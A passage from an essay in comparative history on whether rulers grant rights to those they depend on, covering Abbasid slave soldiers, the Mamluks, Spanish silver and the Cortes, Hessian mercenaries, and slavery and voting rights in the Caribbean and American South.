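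The older elites kept some of their power. The Tahirids held Khurasan for another generation and remained in charge of security in Baghdad. Officials of Iranian descent went on running much of the treasury, because the caliph still needed people who could assess harvests and keep accounts. The groups that the caliph had valued mainly as soldiers lost the most.

Historians disagree about whether the Turks were slaves in any lasting sense. In the older view, which David Ayalon did much to establish, dealers brought boys to Iraq, where the caliph had them trained and converted to Islam. Étienne de la Vaissière argued in *Samarcande et Samarra* (2007) that they were mostly grown men, captured in war and valued for skills they already had, and that they were slaves only briefly before they entered the caliph's service. Critics reply that the sources give his account little support. Some of al-Mu'tasim's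 leading commanders were certainly not slaves, among them al-Afshin, a prince from Central Asia.

The answer affects how dependent on the caliph the soldiers were when they arrived. It matters less for what happened later, because nobody in Samarra could force several thousand armed men to obey.

### Soldiers who chose the caliphs

Al-Mu'tasim's son al-Mutawakkil tried to reduce the Turkish officers' power and planned to confiscate one officer's estates. In December 861 a group of Turkish soldiers killed him at a drinking party, probably with his eldest son's knowledge. Over the next nine years the troops and their commanders installed and removed his successors.

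| Caliph | Reign | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Mutawakkil | 847–861 | Turkish soldiers killed him |
| Al-Muntasir | 861–862 | He died after six months, of illness or poison |
| Al-Musta'in | 862–866 | He abdicated after a civil war, and his rival had him killed |
| Al-Mu'tazz | 866–869 | Unpaid troops deposed him, and he died in their custody |
| Al-Muhtadi | 869–870 | Turkish troops defeated and killed him |

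The soldiers had the same kind of leverage over the caliph that subjects have when he needs them to fight, and more of it because they lived beside the palace. They used it mainly to get money. As commanders fought over the court, less revenue arrived from the provinces, so the caliph fell behind with wages and the troops had another reason to depose him. In 870 ordinary soldiers also turned on their commanders, complaining of late pay and their officers' land grants. They wanted the caliph to take back control from those officers, but did not ask for any wider say in government.

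The people of Baghdad could still make it harder for the army to choose a caliph, but they could not take that choice away. They rioted in 863, partly out of anger that the Turks killed and appointed caliphs as they pleased. When al-Musta'in fled to Baghdad in 865, its citizens helped his regular troops defend the city for most of a year, until his leading general made terms with the other side.

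Provincial commanders gained more from the disorder than ordinary subjects did. Ahmad ibn Tulun, the son of a Turkish slave soldier, arrived in Egypt as governor in 868 and was soon keeping much of its revenue for himself.

The takeover was temporary. Al-Muwaffaq, a brother of the next caliph, regained the army's loyalty by leading it himself, above all in a long war against rebel slaves in southern Iraq. His family held real power for several more decades. Then money ran short again, and in 936 the caliph handed the government to a general. In 945 the Buyids, an Iranian military family, occupied Baghdad and kept the caliphs as figureheads.

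A ruler who replaces his soldiers, whether with slaves or with AI systems, still has to make the replacements obey him. Al-Mu'tasim chose men with no local ties so that they would depend on him, and this worked while he lived. But their lack of local ties also gave them little reason to care about the dynasty once another candidate for the throne offered them more.

### Slave soldiers as rulers of Egypt

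The Ayyubid sultans of Egypt bought large numbers of slave soldiers, called *mamluks* in Arabic. In 1250 the mamluks overthrew them and took the throne. *Land, Property Rights and Institutional Durability in Medieval Egypt* (Blaydes 2018) describes the regime that followed, which lasted until 1517.

The mamluks controlled most of Egypt's farmland as a group. The sultan granted individual soldiers the income from pieces of it in return for service, and could take the grant back. A soldier's son could not inherit the land or his father's status as a mamluk, so each generation of soldiers had to come from abroad, usually as boys bought in slave markets. The mamluks kept Turkic names, dressed differently from Egyptians and mostly married slave women from their own homelands.

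These rules addressed a common worry among rulers, that members of a hereditary elite will favour their families over the state. An officer whose son cannot succeed him has less reason to build up a family estate at the state's expense, and a soldier with no relatives in a village has no family there to spare when he collects taxes. As a result, Egyptians had no patrons, relatives or neighbours among the people who governed them.

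But mamluks still wanted to provide for their children. Blaydes compares land surveys from the late fourteenth and late fifteenth centuries and finds that the share of farmland paying for soldiers fell while the share in religious endowments rose. Endowments were hard for the state to confiscate, so wealthy men could shelter property in them. Individual mamluks were thus reducing the shared land that paid for their army. Blaydes thinks the falling revenue left the regime open to invasion, and the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

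The regime lasted 267 years, during which close to fifty men held the throne for an average of between five and six years each. Slave soldiers made an individual sultan's position dangerous, but they did not make the system of government short-lived. Its Egyptian subjects gained little from the frequent changes of ruler.

### Length of reign in Europe and the Islamic world

Blaydes and Chaney (2013), in *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, tested whether armies of slave soldiers had a wider effect on politics. They compared how long monarchs in Western Europe and the Islamic world held power before 1500. In the eighth century, reigns in the two regions were similar in length. After that, the reigns of Christian kings grew steadily longer relative to those of Muslim sultans.

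Their explanation begins with how rulers raised armies. After the western Roman Empire fell, European kings could collect little tax in money, so they granted land to lords who fought for them and brought armed followers. Muslim rulers had taken over working tax systems in rich provinces such as Egypt and Iraq and could afford to buy soldiers from outside. A European king who mistreated his lords risked losing his army, and the lords had castles from which to resist him. Over time, kings accepted limits on their power. A lord who could rely on those limits had less reason to overthrow the king, so reigns grew longer.

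A sultan with mamluks did not need local notables to fight for him, so they had little to bargain with. This let him rule with fewer limits, but he was at the mercy of his soldiers. In her later paper, Blaydes calls this form of power "concentrated, but brittle". She and Chaney suggest that this may explain why the Glorious Revolution of 1688, in which Parliament replaced one king and restricted the next, happened in England and not in Egypt.

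Magna Carta illustrates the European half of the argument. English landholders could pay a tax called scutage instead of sending knights, and kings spent the money on hired soldiers. In 1215 rebel barons made King John promise not to levy scutage without the common counsel of the kingdom, and to send his foreign troops home. They could see that a king who could buy an army would have less reason to listen to them. Later versions of the charter left out the promise about scutage.

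These limits benefited a small elite. Many English peasants in 1215 were unfree, and the barons who demanded that the king consult them did not offer peasants the same. Blaydes and Chaney explain why local elites could restrain a ruler, and that restraint may have mattered to everyone else only centuries later. Their study also does not show that Egyptians or Iraqis lost a say in government they had previously had. It is mainly about limits that grew in one region but not the other.

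Boucoyannis's work on England also raises a doubt about the mechanism. If Parliament began as a duty that a strong king imposed on his subjects, the barons' ability to resist him cannot be the whole reason England ended up with a powerful assembly.

Length of reign is also an indirect measure of whether a ruler accepts limits, since a tyrant can live to old age and a ruler who respects custom can die early of disease. Succession rules affect the figures too. Where the eldest son inherits, kings often come to the throne young and reign longer. Dynasties that pass power to brothers or choose among grown men will have shorter reigns even if nobody is murdered. The political scientists Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell found in 2014 that European monarchs were less likely to lose their thrones where the eldest son inherited. The spread of that rule could explain part of the gap even if kings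 had all raised their armies in the same way.

The two regions differed in many other ways. Muslim rulers could have sons by several wives and concubines, which left more princes to fight over the succession. The Mongols destroyed the Abbasid caliphate in Baghdad in 1258 but never conquered Western Europe. The Catholic Church could support or oppose a king in ways that had no close parallel in Islam. One could remove some of these differences by comparing Muslim states that bought slave soldiers with similar neighbours that did not, but such neighbours are hard to find because the practice spread so widely after the ninth century.

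## Early modern Europe: silver, foreign subsidies and hired soldiers

Niccolò Machiavelli, a senior official of the Florentine Republic until 1512, saw Italian cities suffer for relying on hired soldiers. In *The Prince*, written in about 1513, he warned that mercenaries fight only for pay, which is not enough to make them die for an employer. He thought an incompetent mercenary commander would lose the war and a skilled one might seize the state. Milan's citizens founded a republic in 1447 and hired Francesco Sforza to defend it, but by 1450 he had made himself their duke. Machiavelli considered troops borrowed from another ruler even more dangerous, because they arrive united and already obey someone else.

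Machiavelli wanted citizens to do the fighting because he thought an armed people protected a city from foreign powers and from tyrants at home. He pointed to Rome, Sparta and the Swiss as peoples who were both armed and free. The Abbasid caliphs' experience with Turkish soldiers fits his warning against relying on outsiders. But the militia he organised for Florence in 1506 fell well short of his ideal, because it recruited peasants from the surrounding countryside who had no political rights in the city and gained none by serving. Spanish infantry routed them at Prato in 1512, and the Medici soon returned to power in Florence.

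Most European rulers ignored his advice for the next 250 years. Wilson, in *‘Mercenary’ contracts as Fiscal-Military Instruments*, notes that almost no European state fought a war without outside help. Bankers lent across borders, merchants supplied weapons and ships, and small princes provided whole regiments in return for subsidies. The kings of Spain and the landgraves of Hesse-Kassel, a small German state, both had a large outside income and an assembly that was supposed to control taxation.

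### American silver and the Cortes of Castile

Castile was the largest of the Spanish kingdoms, and its assembly, the Cortes, voted on new taxes. In 1538 the nobles in the Cortes refused a new sales tax, and the crown stopped summoning them. After that, only representatives of eighteen cities attended.

The Spanish crown took a fifth of the precious metal that private operators mined in its American colonies. Huge silver mines began production in the late 1540s at Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, and the crown later conscripted many of the miners from Andean villages. Drelichman and Voth (2008), in *Institutions and the Resource Curse in Early Modern Spain*, estimate that colonial revenue, nearly all of it from silver, made up about 15 per cent of the crown's income in the third quarter of the sixteenth century. The share later rose to between 20 and 25 per cent, with a peak of 29 per cent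 in 1587–89.

Total revenue more than trebled over the same period, so the crown's income from other sources must have grown at least two and a half times. Silver was therefore a windfall rather than a replacement for taxes. Drelichman and Voth argue that silver still weakened the Cortes, because it let the king borrow and spend first and ask for taxes afterwards.

An early case came in 1520, when Charles V needed a fleet to take him to claim the crown of the Holy Roman Empire. The Cortes voted a tax to pay for it, but the cities disowned their representatives amid allegations of bribery and rose in revolt. The revolt stopped the tax from being collected, so Charles paid for the voyage with treasure plundered from Mexico.

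His son Philip II, who reigned from 1556 to 1598, borrowed much more. Genoese bankers gave him short-term loans because the silver fleets regularly brought him cash to repay them. He also issued long-term bonds and paid the interest out of Castilian taxes. He did not need the approval of the Cortes for any of this. By 1598 the outstanding bonds were worth seven times the crown's annual revenue, whereas Henry VIII of England never managed to borrow more than twice his own.

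When Philip's debts outgrew his income, he stopped paying his creditors and asked the Cortes for higher taxes. By then his armies were in the field, and a refusal could lose the war. Many prominent people in the cities also held his bonds and wanted him to start paying again.

Philip did this in 1575, when the cost of fighting the Dutch Revolt had become too great. The cities paid him a fixed sum each year for the sales tax, equivalent to a rate of 2 or 3 per cent. He asked them to triple it and threatened to collect the full legal rate of 10 per cent himself. The cities knew he had too few officials to do this, so they held out. In 1576, Spanish troops who had gone unpaid for more than a year sacked the loyal city of Antwerp, and the revolt spread. The Cortes agreed to double the payments and added a temporary levy, but won few concessions and no control over how Philip spent the money.

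The cities had leverage in this dispute because the king could not collect the tax without them and his silver was not enough to pay his army. The cities gave way when the war went badly. Drelichman and Voth reply that without silver the bankers would never have lent so much, and Philip would have needed the cities' consent before he went to war. Their argument is plausible, though they accept that nobody can know how Castilian politics would have developed without the mines.

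The Cortes won better terms after 1588, when the defeat of the Armada, Philip's fleet against England, cost him about a year's revenue. He asked for a new set of taxes on consumption, the *millones*. This time the Cortes granted the money for a few years at a time and attached conditions. The cities collected it and were supposed to hand it over only if the crown had kept to the agreement. They also dominated the commission that checked whether it had. The Cortes won these terms even though silver income was close to its peak, because Philip's wars cost far more than the silver brought in.

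The commission never managed to stop the crown from spending the money as it liked. From the 1620s the king filled it with his own representatives, and in 1647 the royal Council of Finance absorbed it. After 1663 the Cortes met only for ceremonies.

These dates fit poorly with the theory that silver destroyed the Cortes. It met almost continuously under Philip II and his son, when silver was plentiful, and stopped after silver income had dwindled, when the crown should have needed the Cortes more. Drelichman and Voth answer that practices formed during the boom outlasted it. The crown had also found another way to get consent. After the last working Cortes, it asked each city separately to renew the *millones*, so the cities could still bargain but no longer did so together.

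The French king had no silver mines, yet France's national assembly, the Estates General, did not meet between 1615 and 1789. In *Kings as Judges*, Boucoyannis argues that towns in France and Castile made bold demands but could not keep their bargaining power without the nobility's support. She thinks Castile's assembly, the Cortes, lasted longer than the Estates General because the Castilian crown was stronger early on than the French crown. The nobles left the Cortes seven years before the Spanish discovered silver at Potosí, so silver from there cannot explain why the Castilian towns lacked their support.

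Like the Cortes, the Castilian clergy bargained with the crown. *Clerical Opposition in Habsburg Castile* (Perrone 2001) shows that they held their own assembly to negotiate what they paid, which came to more than 27 million ducats over the sixteenth century. In 1519, 1533 and 1556 they suspended church services to put pressure on the crown.

Silver probably made the Cortes weaker than it would otherwise have been, mainly by making Philip's loans possible. Silver alone is much less likely to have ended it.

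### Hesse-Kassel rents out its army

The rulers of Hesse-Kassel, a poor farming country of about 275,000 people, began renting regiments to richer states in 1677. In the mid-eighteenth century, Landgrave William VIII compared his soldiers to Spain's silver, saying "These troops are our Peru" (quoted by the military historian Dennis Showalter in an article on HistoryNet). The landgrave's income came from abroad, as the Spanish king's silver did, but he needed his own subjects to earn it.

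In 1762 William's son, Frederick II, divided the country into districts, and each had to keep one regiment filled for service abroad and another for defence at home. Men aged 16 to 30 were liable to serve, but those with more than 250 thalers in property could pay instead, and many craftsmen and men whose farms depended on them were exempt. The regiments that went abroad mostly took men without land or work. About one household in four had a man in the army, compared with one in fourteen in Prussia.

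The Hessian state used force to keep its army up to strength. If a son emigrated to avoid service, officials could imprison his parents until he reported for duty. According to GHDI, an archive of German historical documents, many recruits from other parts of Germany were also forced into Hessian service. Zürcher, in *Fighting for a Living*, defines a mercenary as a soldier who can choose between employers. Most Hessian soldiers could not, because their ruler chose which government to rent them to.

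Britain was his best customer. In January 1776 Frederick agreed to supply 12,000 men to fight the American rebels. The nineteenth-century historian Edward Lowell, in *The Treaties*, gives the terms:

- Britain paid a little over £7 for each man supplied, or about £87,000 for the original 12,000.
- It paid a further £108,281 a year until one year after the troops came home.
- It promised to defend Hesse-Kassel against attack, and it also settled an old debt of nearly £42,000 that it had previously refused to pay.

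The Duke of Brunswick's treaty with Britain had a clause granting him a bonus for each soldier killed. Frederick's treaty had no such clause, contrary to a popular story.

Lowell counts 16,992 men from Hesse-Kassel among nearly 30,000 German troops. The publisher's summary of Ingrao's *The Hessian Mercenary State* (2003) gives 19,000, and other estimates go as high as 25,000. Showalter writes that about 5,000 of them died, most from disease, and that between 2,500 and 3,100 went missing. Many of the missing had stayed in America.

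The people who remained at home gained a good deal. Foreign subsidies covered about half of the state's budget between 1702 and 1765, and taxes fell by about a third between the early 1760s and 1784. Frederick paid for schools, roads and hospitals, including one where unmarried women could give birth. He also spent money on a lavish court and new buildings in his capital. Ingrao concludes that he was less evil than his reputation suggests, though not as enlightened as one might wish.

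The diet, an assembly of nobles, merchants and townsmen, was supposed to control the state's money. The subsidies weakened that control because they went into a military treasury that the landgrave ran himself. The diet did not resist, and it enthusiastically supported the American treaty. Its members had lower taxes and a government that spent freely. The diet mainly represented people with property, who could usually keep their sons out of the regiments that went to America, and the men who did go had no seat in the diet.

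The diet became less enthusiastic about the system when it began to affect landed families. A 1773 law favoured passing a farm to a single heir, which left many younger sons landless and therefore liable to conscription. Families brought many lawsuits, and farms suffered because so many men were away. The next landgrave, who took over in 1785, revised the inheritance laws and cut the term of service from 24 years to 12, though he also abolished most exemptions. Subjects won some policy changes because the landgrave needed soldiers and farm labour, but they did not gain political rights.

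Hesse-Kassel had one of the highest military participation ratios in Europe, so under Andreski's theory it should have been a more equal society than it was. It also counts against the argument that elites share power because they cannot force soldiers to fight hard, since Hessian troops had an excellent reputation. Showalter attributes this partly to a strict Calvinist upbringing and partly to pay, which could buy a careful soldier a cow or two pigs a month. At least a third of each company was usually on leave, working for extra money. The landgrave could get willing soldiers by offering wages and leave, so he did not need to offer them a vote.

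Hiring German soldiers also made the British king less dependent on his own subjects. Baer (2015), in *The Decision to Hire German Troops in the War of American Independence*, writes that Germans made up a third of the British army in North America in 1778 and 1779. The war had only lukewarm support in Britain, and George III was reluctant to raise new regiments there. His critics called hiring foreigners part of a plot against English liberties. In America, news of the treaties helped radicals persuade other colonists that the king no longer regarded them as his subjects, and strengthened the case for independence.

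Hired soldiers let George III keep fighting some of his own subjects for years, but he still had to ask Parliament for the money to pay for them.

### Did heavy demands destroy assemblies?

Downing (2020), in *The Military Revolution and Political Change*, first published in 1992, argues that assemblies tended to fall where rulers needed a lot from their subjects. The thesis that rulers grant rights to people they need implies almost the opposite. Medieval Western Europe had assemblies, property rights and strong local government, which gave it a good start towards democracy. Between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries, large standing armies with guns and expensive fortresses replaced small feudal forces. A ruler who had to pay for such an army out of a poor country needed officials who could take men and money every year, so he broke the assemblies that stood in the way. Representative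 government survived where a state could get its resources elsewhere, or where geography protected it from invasion.

According to a review in Chronicles, many nobles and townsmen supported the change because they feared conquest. In Poland, for example, the nobles kept a powerful assembly and would not pay for a large army, and by 1795 the country's neighbours had divided all of it among themselves.

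England fits Downing's argument well until 1689. The sea protected it, so its kings had no permanent army large enough to collect taxes by force. When Charles I needed money to fight the Scots in 1640, he had to recall Parliament after eleven years without it. But from 1689 England fought a series of major wars against France, and it came to tax a larger share of national income than France did. Parliament met every year and grew stronger. Downing's argument can explain part of this, because Britain hired many foreign soldiers. In 1760 only 22,000 of the 90,000 men in its army in Germany were British. Britain taxed its people heavily but did not conscript most of them.

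The Dutch Republic was similar. It was small and rich, and Zürcher notes that it kept relying on hired soldiers after most large states had begun to build more national armies. Its people nonetheless paid some of the heaviest taxes in Europe. The merchants who dominated its town councils and provincial assemblies approved the taxes, and many also lent to the state, so they had good reason to make the system work. The army caused trouble in 1650, as Machiavelli would have expected. William II, the Prince of Orange, sent troops against Amsterdam after the province of Holland tried to reduce the army to save money. Amsterdam had to compromise, but William died later that year, and Holland then did without a prince as its military leader for more than twenty years.

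Prussia is Downing's best case. Brandenburg, the core of the later kingdom, lost between 40 and 50 per cent of its population in the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648, according to The National Interest's *On the Fritz*. Its ruler, Frederick William, then built an army, which reached 31,000 men by 1688, and a tax system to support it. In 1653 the Brandenburg diet granted him money for six years, and in return he confirmed the nobles' power over their peasants. He kept collecting the money after the six years ended, and the full diet never met again. He also received subsidies from foreign governments, but they were not enough to save the diet.

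The three cases suggest that the total tax burden mattered less than how a ruler could collect taxes. The English and Dutch governments depended on merchants and lenders, whose money was as hard to seize as that of Tilly's Italian merchants. Brandenburg's ruler, like the tsars, had made a private bargain with the nobles who controlled the peasants. In terms of the earlier worked example, consent was worth much more to the English and Dutch governments than to Brandenburg's.

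The dependence thesis therefore needs a qualification. A ruler who urgently needs his subjects' money or service may offer them rights in return, but if he can build an administration that takes what he needs by force, that need also gives him a reason to abolish their assembly. Outside income gives him less reason to do so, though it also reduces his subjects' leverage. The landgrave of Hesse-Kassel, for example, had little reason to abolish his diet, since British subsidies covered so much of his spending and the diet rarely refused him anything.

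## The slave societies of the American South and the Caribbean

Planters in the Caribbean and the American South needed their workers more than most kings needed their taxpayers. Enslaved people grew nearly all the sugar and most of the cotton that made the planters rich, yet they had no political rights and almost no other rights. In 1860 the United States had almost four million enslaved people, about a third of the population of the slave states. According to the South Carolina Encyclopedia's *Slave Codes*, South Carolina's code of 1740, passed after an uprising the year before, denied enslaved people the protection of English common law and remained the basis of slavery there until 1865.

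Enslaved workers had a little leverage, because they could slow down, break tools or run away, and owners sometimes allowed them garden plots or free Sundays to prevent unrest. But an owner could sell a worker's children, and patrols hunted down people who ran away.

### Scarce workers and free land

The economist Evsey Domar thought that landowners had the most to gain from forced labour where workers were scarce. *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (Domar, 1970) begins with Russia, where peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. The tsars were fighting long wars and could not pay for enough soldiers out of taxes, so they gave soldiers land to live on. Conquests along the Volga then opened up better land. Peasants moved there, and landowners competed for those who stayed. Because it needed soldiers, the government gradually took away the peasants' right to leave.

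Suppose a family can grow 100 sacks of grain a year on free land. A landowner must offer it about 100 to work for him, which leaves him nothing. Owning all the land does not help landowners much, because they are short of workers and will bid against one another. But if the family may not leave, its landowner can take 50 sacks and leave it the other 50. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do no work cannot all exist together, though any two can. The northern United States had free land and free farmers, while the South had free land and rich planters, who used slaves.

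An owner may keep his slaves even if free workers would produce more, because free workers also cost more. In Domar's notation, he keeps them unless P_f − P_s > W_f − W_s, where P is what a free worker or a slave produces and W is what each costs. If a free worker produces 120 and costs 80, while a slave produces 100 and costs 30, the owner makes 40 from the free worker and 70 from the slave. He keeps the slave, although the country would produce more if he hired the free worker instead. New technology can make slavery more profitable, as the cotton gin, a machine for cleaning cotton, did in America.

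Domar expected slavery to end more reliably where population grew until wages fell to bare subsistence. A free worker would then cost little more than a slave, so there would be no point in owning people, and slaves would become "free provided they stay poor". On this argument, workers can gain their freedom because employers need them less, the opposite of what the dependence thesis predicts.

He did not think scarcity alone decided whether labour was free. Free land produces free farmers unless a government intervenes, and a government can impose serfdom even where land is scarce. He also admitted that he had no good explanation for why serfdom did not return in England when the Black Death killed much of the population after 1348.

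*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) models an employer who decides how much to spend on force ("guns") and offers a wage for good results. A worker who refuses gets what she could earn elsewhere minus the harm the employer does her before she escapes. If she could earn 50 elsewhere and he can do her harm worth 30, she will accept any terms worth at least 20 to her.

In the model, employers pay workers when they succeed. Workers who try harder succeed more often, so an employer who wants more effort saves more by using force to hold the wage down. Coerced workers therefore work harder than free ones and are worse off, and the most productive employers treat them worst. Workers with better alternatives suffer less force.

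A shortage of workers affects coercion in two opposite ways. Output falls and prices rise, so each worker's effort is worth more and employers use more force. But other employers, often in towns, also have to offer more, which makes force less worthwhile. Coercion increases if scarcity raises the value of what workers produce by more than it raises what they could get elsewhere. After the Black Death, peasants in western Europe could go to the towns. Eastern Europe had fewer and weaker towns, and western buyers were paying well for its crops when its population fell, so landlords tightened serfdom. Acemoglu and Wolitzky present this explanation as plausible rather than proven. In a test on Bohemia, Klein and Ogilvie found that economic conditions helped to shape serfdom there, though politics could matter too.

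A sugar island was close to the worst case for workers, because sugar sold well abroad and anyone who escaped had almost nowhere to go.

### White servants in Barbados

The first English planters in Barbados mostly used white servants, who signed contracts called indentures to work for five to ten years. In return they received their passage, food and lodging, and £10 or goods of that value when the contract ended. Planters turned to sugar in the 1640s and bought enslaved Africans to grow it. By the mid-1650s Black people outnumbered white people on the island.

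Recruiters had told servants that they would receive ten acres when their contracts ended, but few did. *White Labour in Black Slave Plantation Society and Economy* (Beckles, 1980) describes how Governor Henry Hawley and his brother obtained 2,000 acres by claiming that 200 of their servants were about to finish their terms, though they had never employed more than 90. They sold the land. Voting required more than ten acres, so landless former servants could not vote.

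In the 1650s an unskilled free man expected to earn 15 to 17 pence a day. By the 1670s competition from slaves had cut this to four or five pence. Government action raised it to about 22 pence by the early 1690s, when the governor estimated that a man needed at least 15 to live. Carpenters and masons still earned five shillings (60 pence) a day, but owners were training slaves in these trades too. The builders of one fort in 1688 and 1689 hired 75 slaves at a shilling a day each. By 1700, Beckles writes, slaves had clearly won the competition for skilled work.

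Acemoglu and Wolitzky expect coercion to be rarer in skilled work, partly because workers have little reason to learn skills that only make them more valuable to the person coercing them. Owners in Barbados overcame this difficulty in many crafts. Skilled workers' leverage is therefore less secure than it looks if an employer can train people who cannot leave.

Some planters tried to protect white workers. Sir Peter Colleton asked the island's Assembly in 1670 to confine enslaved craftsmen to their owners' plantations, but many members hired slaves themselves and the Assembly refused. It later banned Black workers from the ships and docks, mainly to stop slaves from escaping. Absentee planters in London suggested making clothes on the island to employ the poor, but the Assembly dropped the idea after English merchants objected. Many former servants emigrated.

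### Why planters still wanted white men

Planters no longer needed white men in the fields, but they wanted them in the militia in case of invasion or a slave revolt. Colonial assemblies therefore passed deficiency laws, which made owners keep white men in proportion to their slaves. Laws of Enslavement and Freedom, an online collection of colonial statutes, includes an Antiguan act of 1677 that required one "Christian" manservant for every ten working slaves. Owners who could not find enough servants had to supply men for the guard at the same rate.

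South Carolina's version, also in Laws of Enslavement and Freedom, dates from 1726. It required two white men on each plantation and another for every ten Black men above the first twenty, so the owner of fifty enslaved men had to keep five. The act's title gave its purposes as securing the province against "Negro Insurrections" and encouraging poor people by employing them. A Jamaican act of 1716, in the same source, also tried to protect particular jobs. It barred slaves from working as coopers or porters, but sugar planters could still have casks made on their own estates.

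Many owners found it cheaper to pay the fine than to meet the quota for white servants. By the late eighteenth century, Antigua's quota had fallen to one white servant for every forty slaves, according to the nineteenth-century history *Antigua and the Antiguans*. The book gives the island's population in 1800 as about 3,000 white people and 36,000 Black people. Disease and emigration also made the militia hard to maintain. Jamaican records in British History Online's *America and West Indies* (1904) show that one regiment shrank from 523 men to 350 between August 1695 and July 1696, and another from 530 to 200.

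This need for soldiers brought poor white men jobs but not the vote. In 1695 Governor Francis Russell complained that hundreds of former servants in Barbados never got fresh meat or a dram of rum from the planters, and that such treatment would drive poor whites off the island. The historian Eric Williams writes in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Russell wanted to give the vote to every white man with two acres. Candidates would then have to offer these men food and drink at the yearly elections. Russell's proposal fits the dependence thesis, which predicts a wider franchise in return for military service.

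The planters paid for soldiers instead. Between 1696 and 1700, Beckles reports, they spent £36,000 to bring in more than 2,000 "military tenants", mainly disbanded English soldiers, to hold down servants and slaves. Jamaica's planters could also call on regular British troops, and in 1774 their assembly raised money to support two regiments.

The planters needed the white poor but also had reason to fear them. In 1647 servants in Barbados planned to kill the planters and take over the island, and the authorities executed eighteen of the leaders. Irish servants, who made up 40 to 50 per cent of the total between 1650 and 1690, sometimes joined slaves in hiding or in plots. The government disarmed the free Irish in 1656. Laws of Enslavement and Freedom notes that in 1661, amid growing unrest, the Assembly passed a servant code, a slave code and a militia act together.

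Colonies sometimes needed slaves to fight too. *Militia Laws of Carolina and Georgia* quotes a 1708 report by South Carolina's governor, which describes a militia of 950 white men and about as many enslaved men, each armed with a gun or lance. South Carolina armed these slaves while their masters were still in control. In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, slaves had already armed themselves and broken the planters' control in a revolt in 1791, and they gained much more from military service. In 1793 French officials, who were also facing Spanish and British forces, offered freedom to slaves who would fight for France, then extended it to all slaves in the colony. The government in Paris abolished slavery in all its colonies the next year. When Napoleon sent an army to regain control in 1802, the former slaves defeated it and founded an independent state.

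### Poor whites in the cotton states

Slavery also reduced the demand for free labour in the American South. In *Masterless Men* (2017), Keri Leigh Merritt studies white southerners who owned neither land nor slaves, perhaps a third of the white population by the 1850s. She argues that as owners moved slaves into the cotton states, landless white men found less work and lower pay, because employers could hire slaves from their owners instead. Local authorities jailed poor whites for vagrancy, debt and illegal trade with slaves. Merritt also argues that illiteracy, taxes and pressure from richer neighbours kept many of them from using the vote.

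However, white men were gaining the legal right to vote during the same decades. Virginia dropped its property test in 1851, and North Carolina dropped its last one, for state senate elections, in 1857. South Carolina still had a property rule, but white men could qualify by residence instead. Historians estimate that about 60 to 75 per cent of eligible southern men voted in presidential elections from 1840 to 1860. Merritt may still be right about the poorest, since overall turnout may not reflect theirs. But poor white men still had the legal right to vote after their labour had lost much of its value, and in several states they had only just gained it.

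One possible reason is that planters needed poor white men to help control slaves. Reformers at Virginia's constitutional convention of 1829–30 argued that a wider franchise would give all white men a stake in the state's defence. Alexander Keyssar, in *The Right to Vote* (2000), thinks such arguments helped their cause. But Virginia had already made men serve on slave patrols for more than a century when it abolished the property test. Sally Hadden's *Slave Patrols* (2001) also finds that many patrollers in Virginia and the Carolinas owned property.

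Explaining the vote by war service has a similar problem. Mississippi's constitution of 1817 linked the two directly, letting white men qualify to vote either by enrolling in the militia or by paying a tax. But the South's greatest need for soldiers came in the Civil War of 1861 to 1865, after nearly all white men had the vote. The Confederacy, the government of the states that had left the Union, began conscription in 1862. It soon exempted one white man on each plantation with twenty or more slaves, for much the same reason that colonies had passed deficiency laws. Poor soldiers resented the exemption, but their votes did not stop it.

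Racial ideology helps to explain whom legislators allowed to vote. Tennessee in 1834 and North Carolina in 1835 took the vote away from free Black men while making their constitutions more democratic for white men. Politicians could tell a landless white man that he was the planter's equal because neither of them was Black. However, Barbadian planters also wrote laws that set white people above Black people, but still denied poor white men the vote.

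Competition for settlers and votes probably explains the wider franchise better than the need to guard slaves does. Northern states dropped property tests for voting in the same period without having slaves to guard, so slavery cannot be the main cause. The economic historians Stanley Engerman and Kenneth Sokoloff argue that new states offered a broad franchise partly to attract settlers, and older states then had to consider how many people might leave. Political parties also wanted new voters. Poor white southerners had leverage because they could move west and because rival politicians wanted their support, even if no planter wanted their labour. That leverage did less for their wages, and white craftsmen who asked southern legislatures to keep slaves out of their trades mostly had as little success as those in Barbados.

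### Black soldiers and the vote

During the Civil War, hundreds of thousands of enslaved people escaped to the Union army or came under its control as it advanced, which deprived the Confederacy of their labour. The federal government also needed soldiers, and after Abraham Lincoln's Emancipation Proclamation of January 1863 it recruited Black men in large numbers. About 180,000 served, roughly a tenth of all the men in the Union army. In March 1864 Lincoln privately suggested to the governor of Louisiana that some Black men should have the vote, especially those who had fought. He said much the same in public in April 1865, three days before he was shot.

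Military service gave Black men a strong claim to the vote, but it was not enough to win it. After the fighting ended in 1865, white voters in Connecticut, Wisconsin and Minnesota refused to give Black men the vote. Congress did not require most of the former Confederacy to let them vote until 1867. By Ingesson and colleagues' test, the vote should have come during the war if the need for soldiers had been decisive.

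By 1867 the Republicans, who controlled Congress, needed Black men as voters. The Constitution had counted each slave as three-fifths of a person when allotting seats in the House of Representatives. Now that former slaves counted in full, the South would gain seats, and if only white men voted, the Republicans' opponents would probably fill them. Many Republicans also believed in equal rights, or thought freed people could not protect themselves without the vote. The Fifteenth Amendment of 1870 forbade every state to deny the vote because of race. Black southerners voted in large numbers during these years, known as Reconstruction, and roughly 2,000 Black men held public office.

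### Taking the vote from people whose labour planters needed

White Democrats had regained control of every southern state by 1877, often through violence and fraud. Black men kept voting in many places until the southern states rewrote their voting rules between 1890 and 1908. Mississippi was first, adopting a poll tax and a test of whether a man could read or explain the state constitution. Louisiana tightened registration and then, in 1898, adopted a constitution with a literacy or property test. A "grandfather clause" excused from the test men who could have voted before 1867, and their sons and grandsons, almost all of them white.

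| Registered voters in Louisiana | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| January 1897 | 130,344 | 164,088 |
| March 1900 | 5,320 | 125,437 |

By 1904 only 1,342 Black voters remained. White registration also fell by nearly a quarter between 1897 and 1900. J. Morgan Kousser's *The Shaping of Southern Politics* (1974) helps to explain why. Democratic leaders wanted to weaken every opposition party, including those that appealed to poor white farmers.

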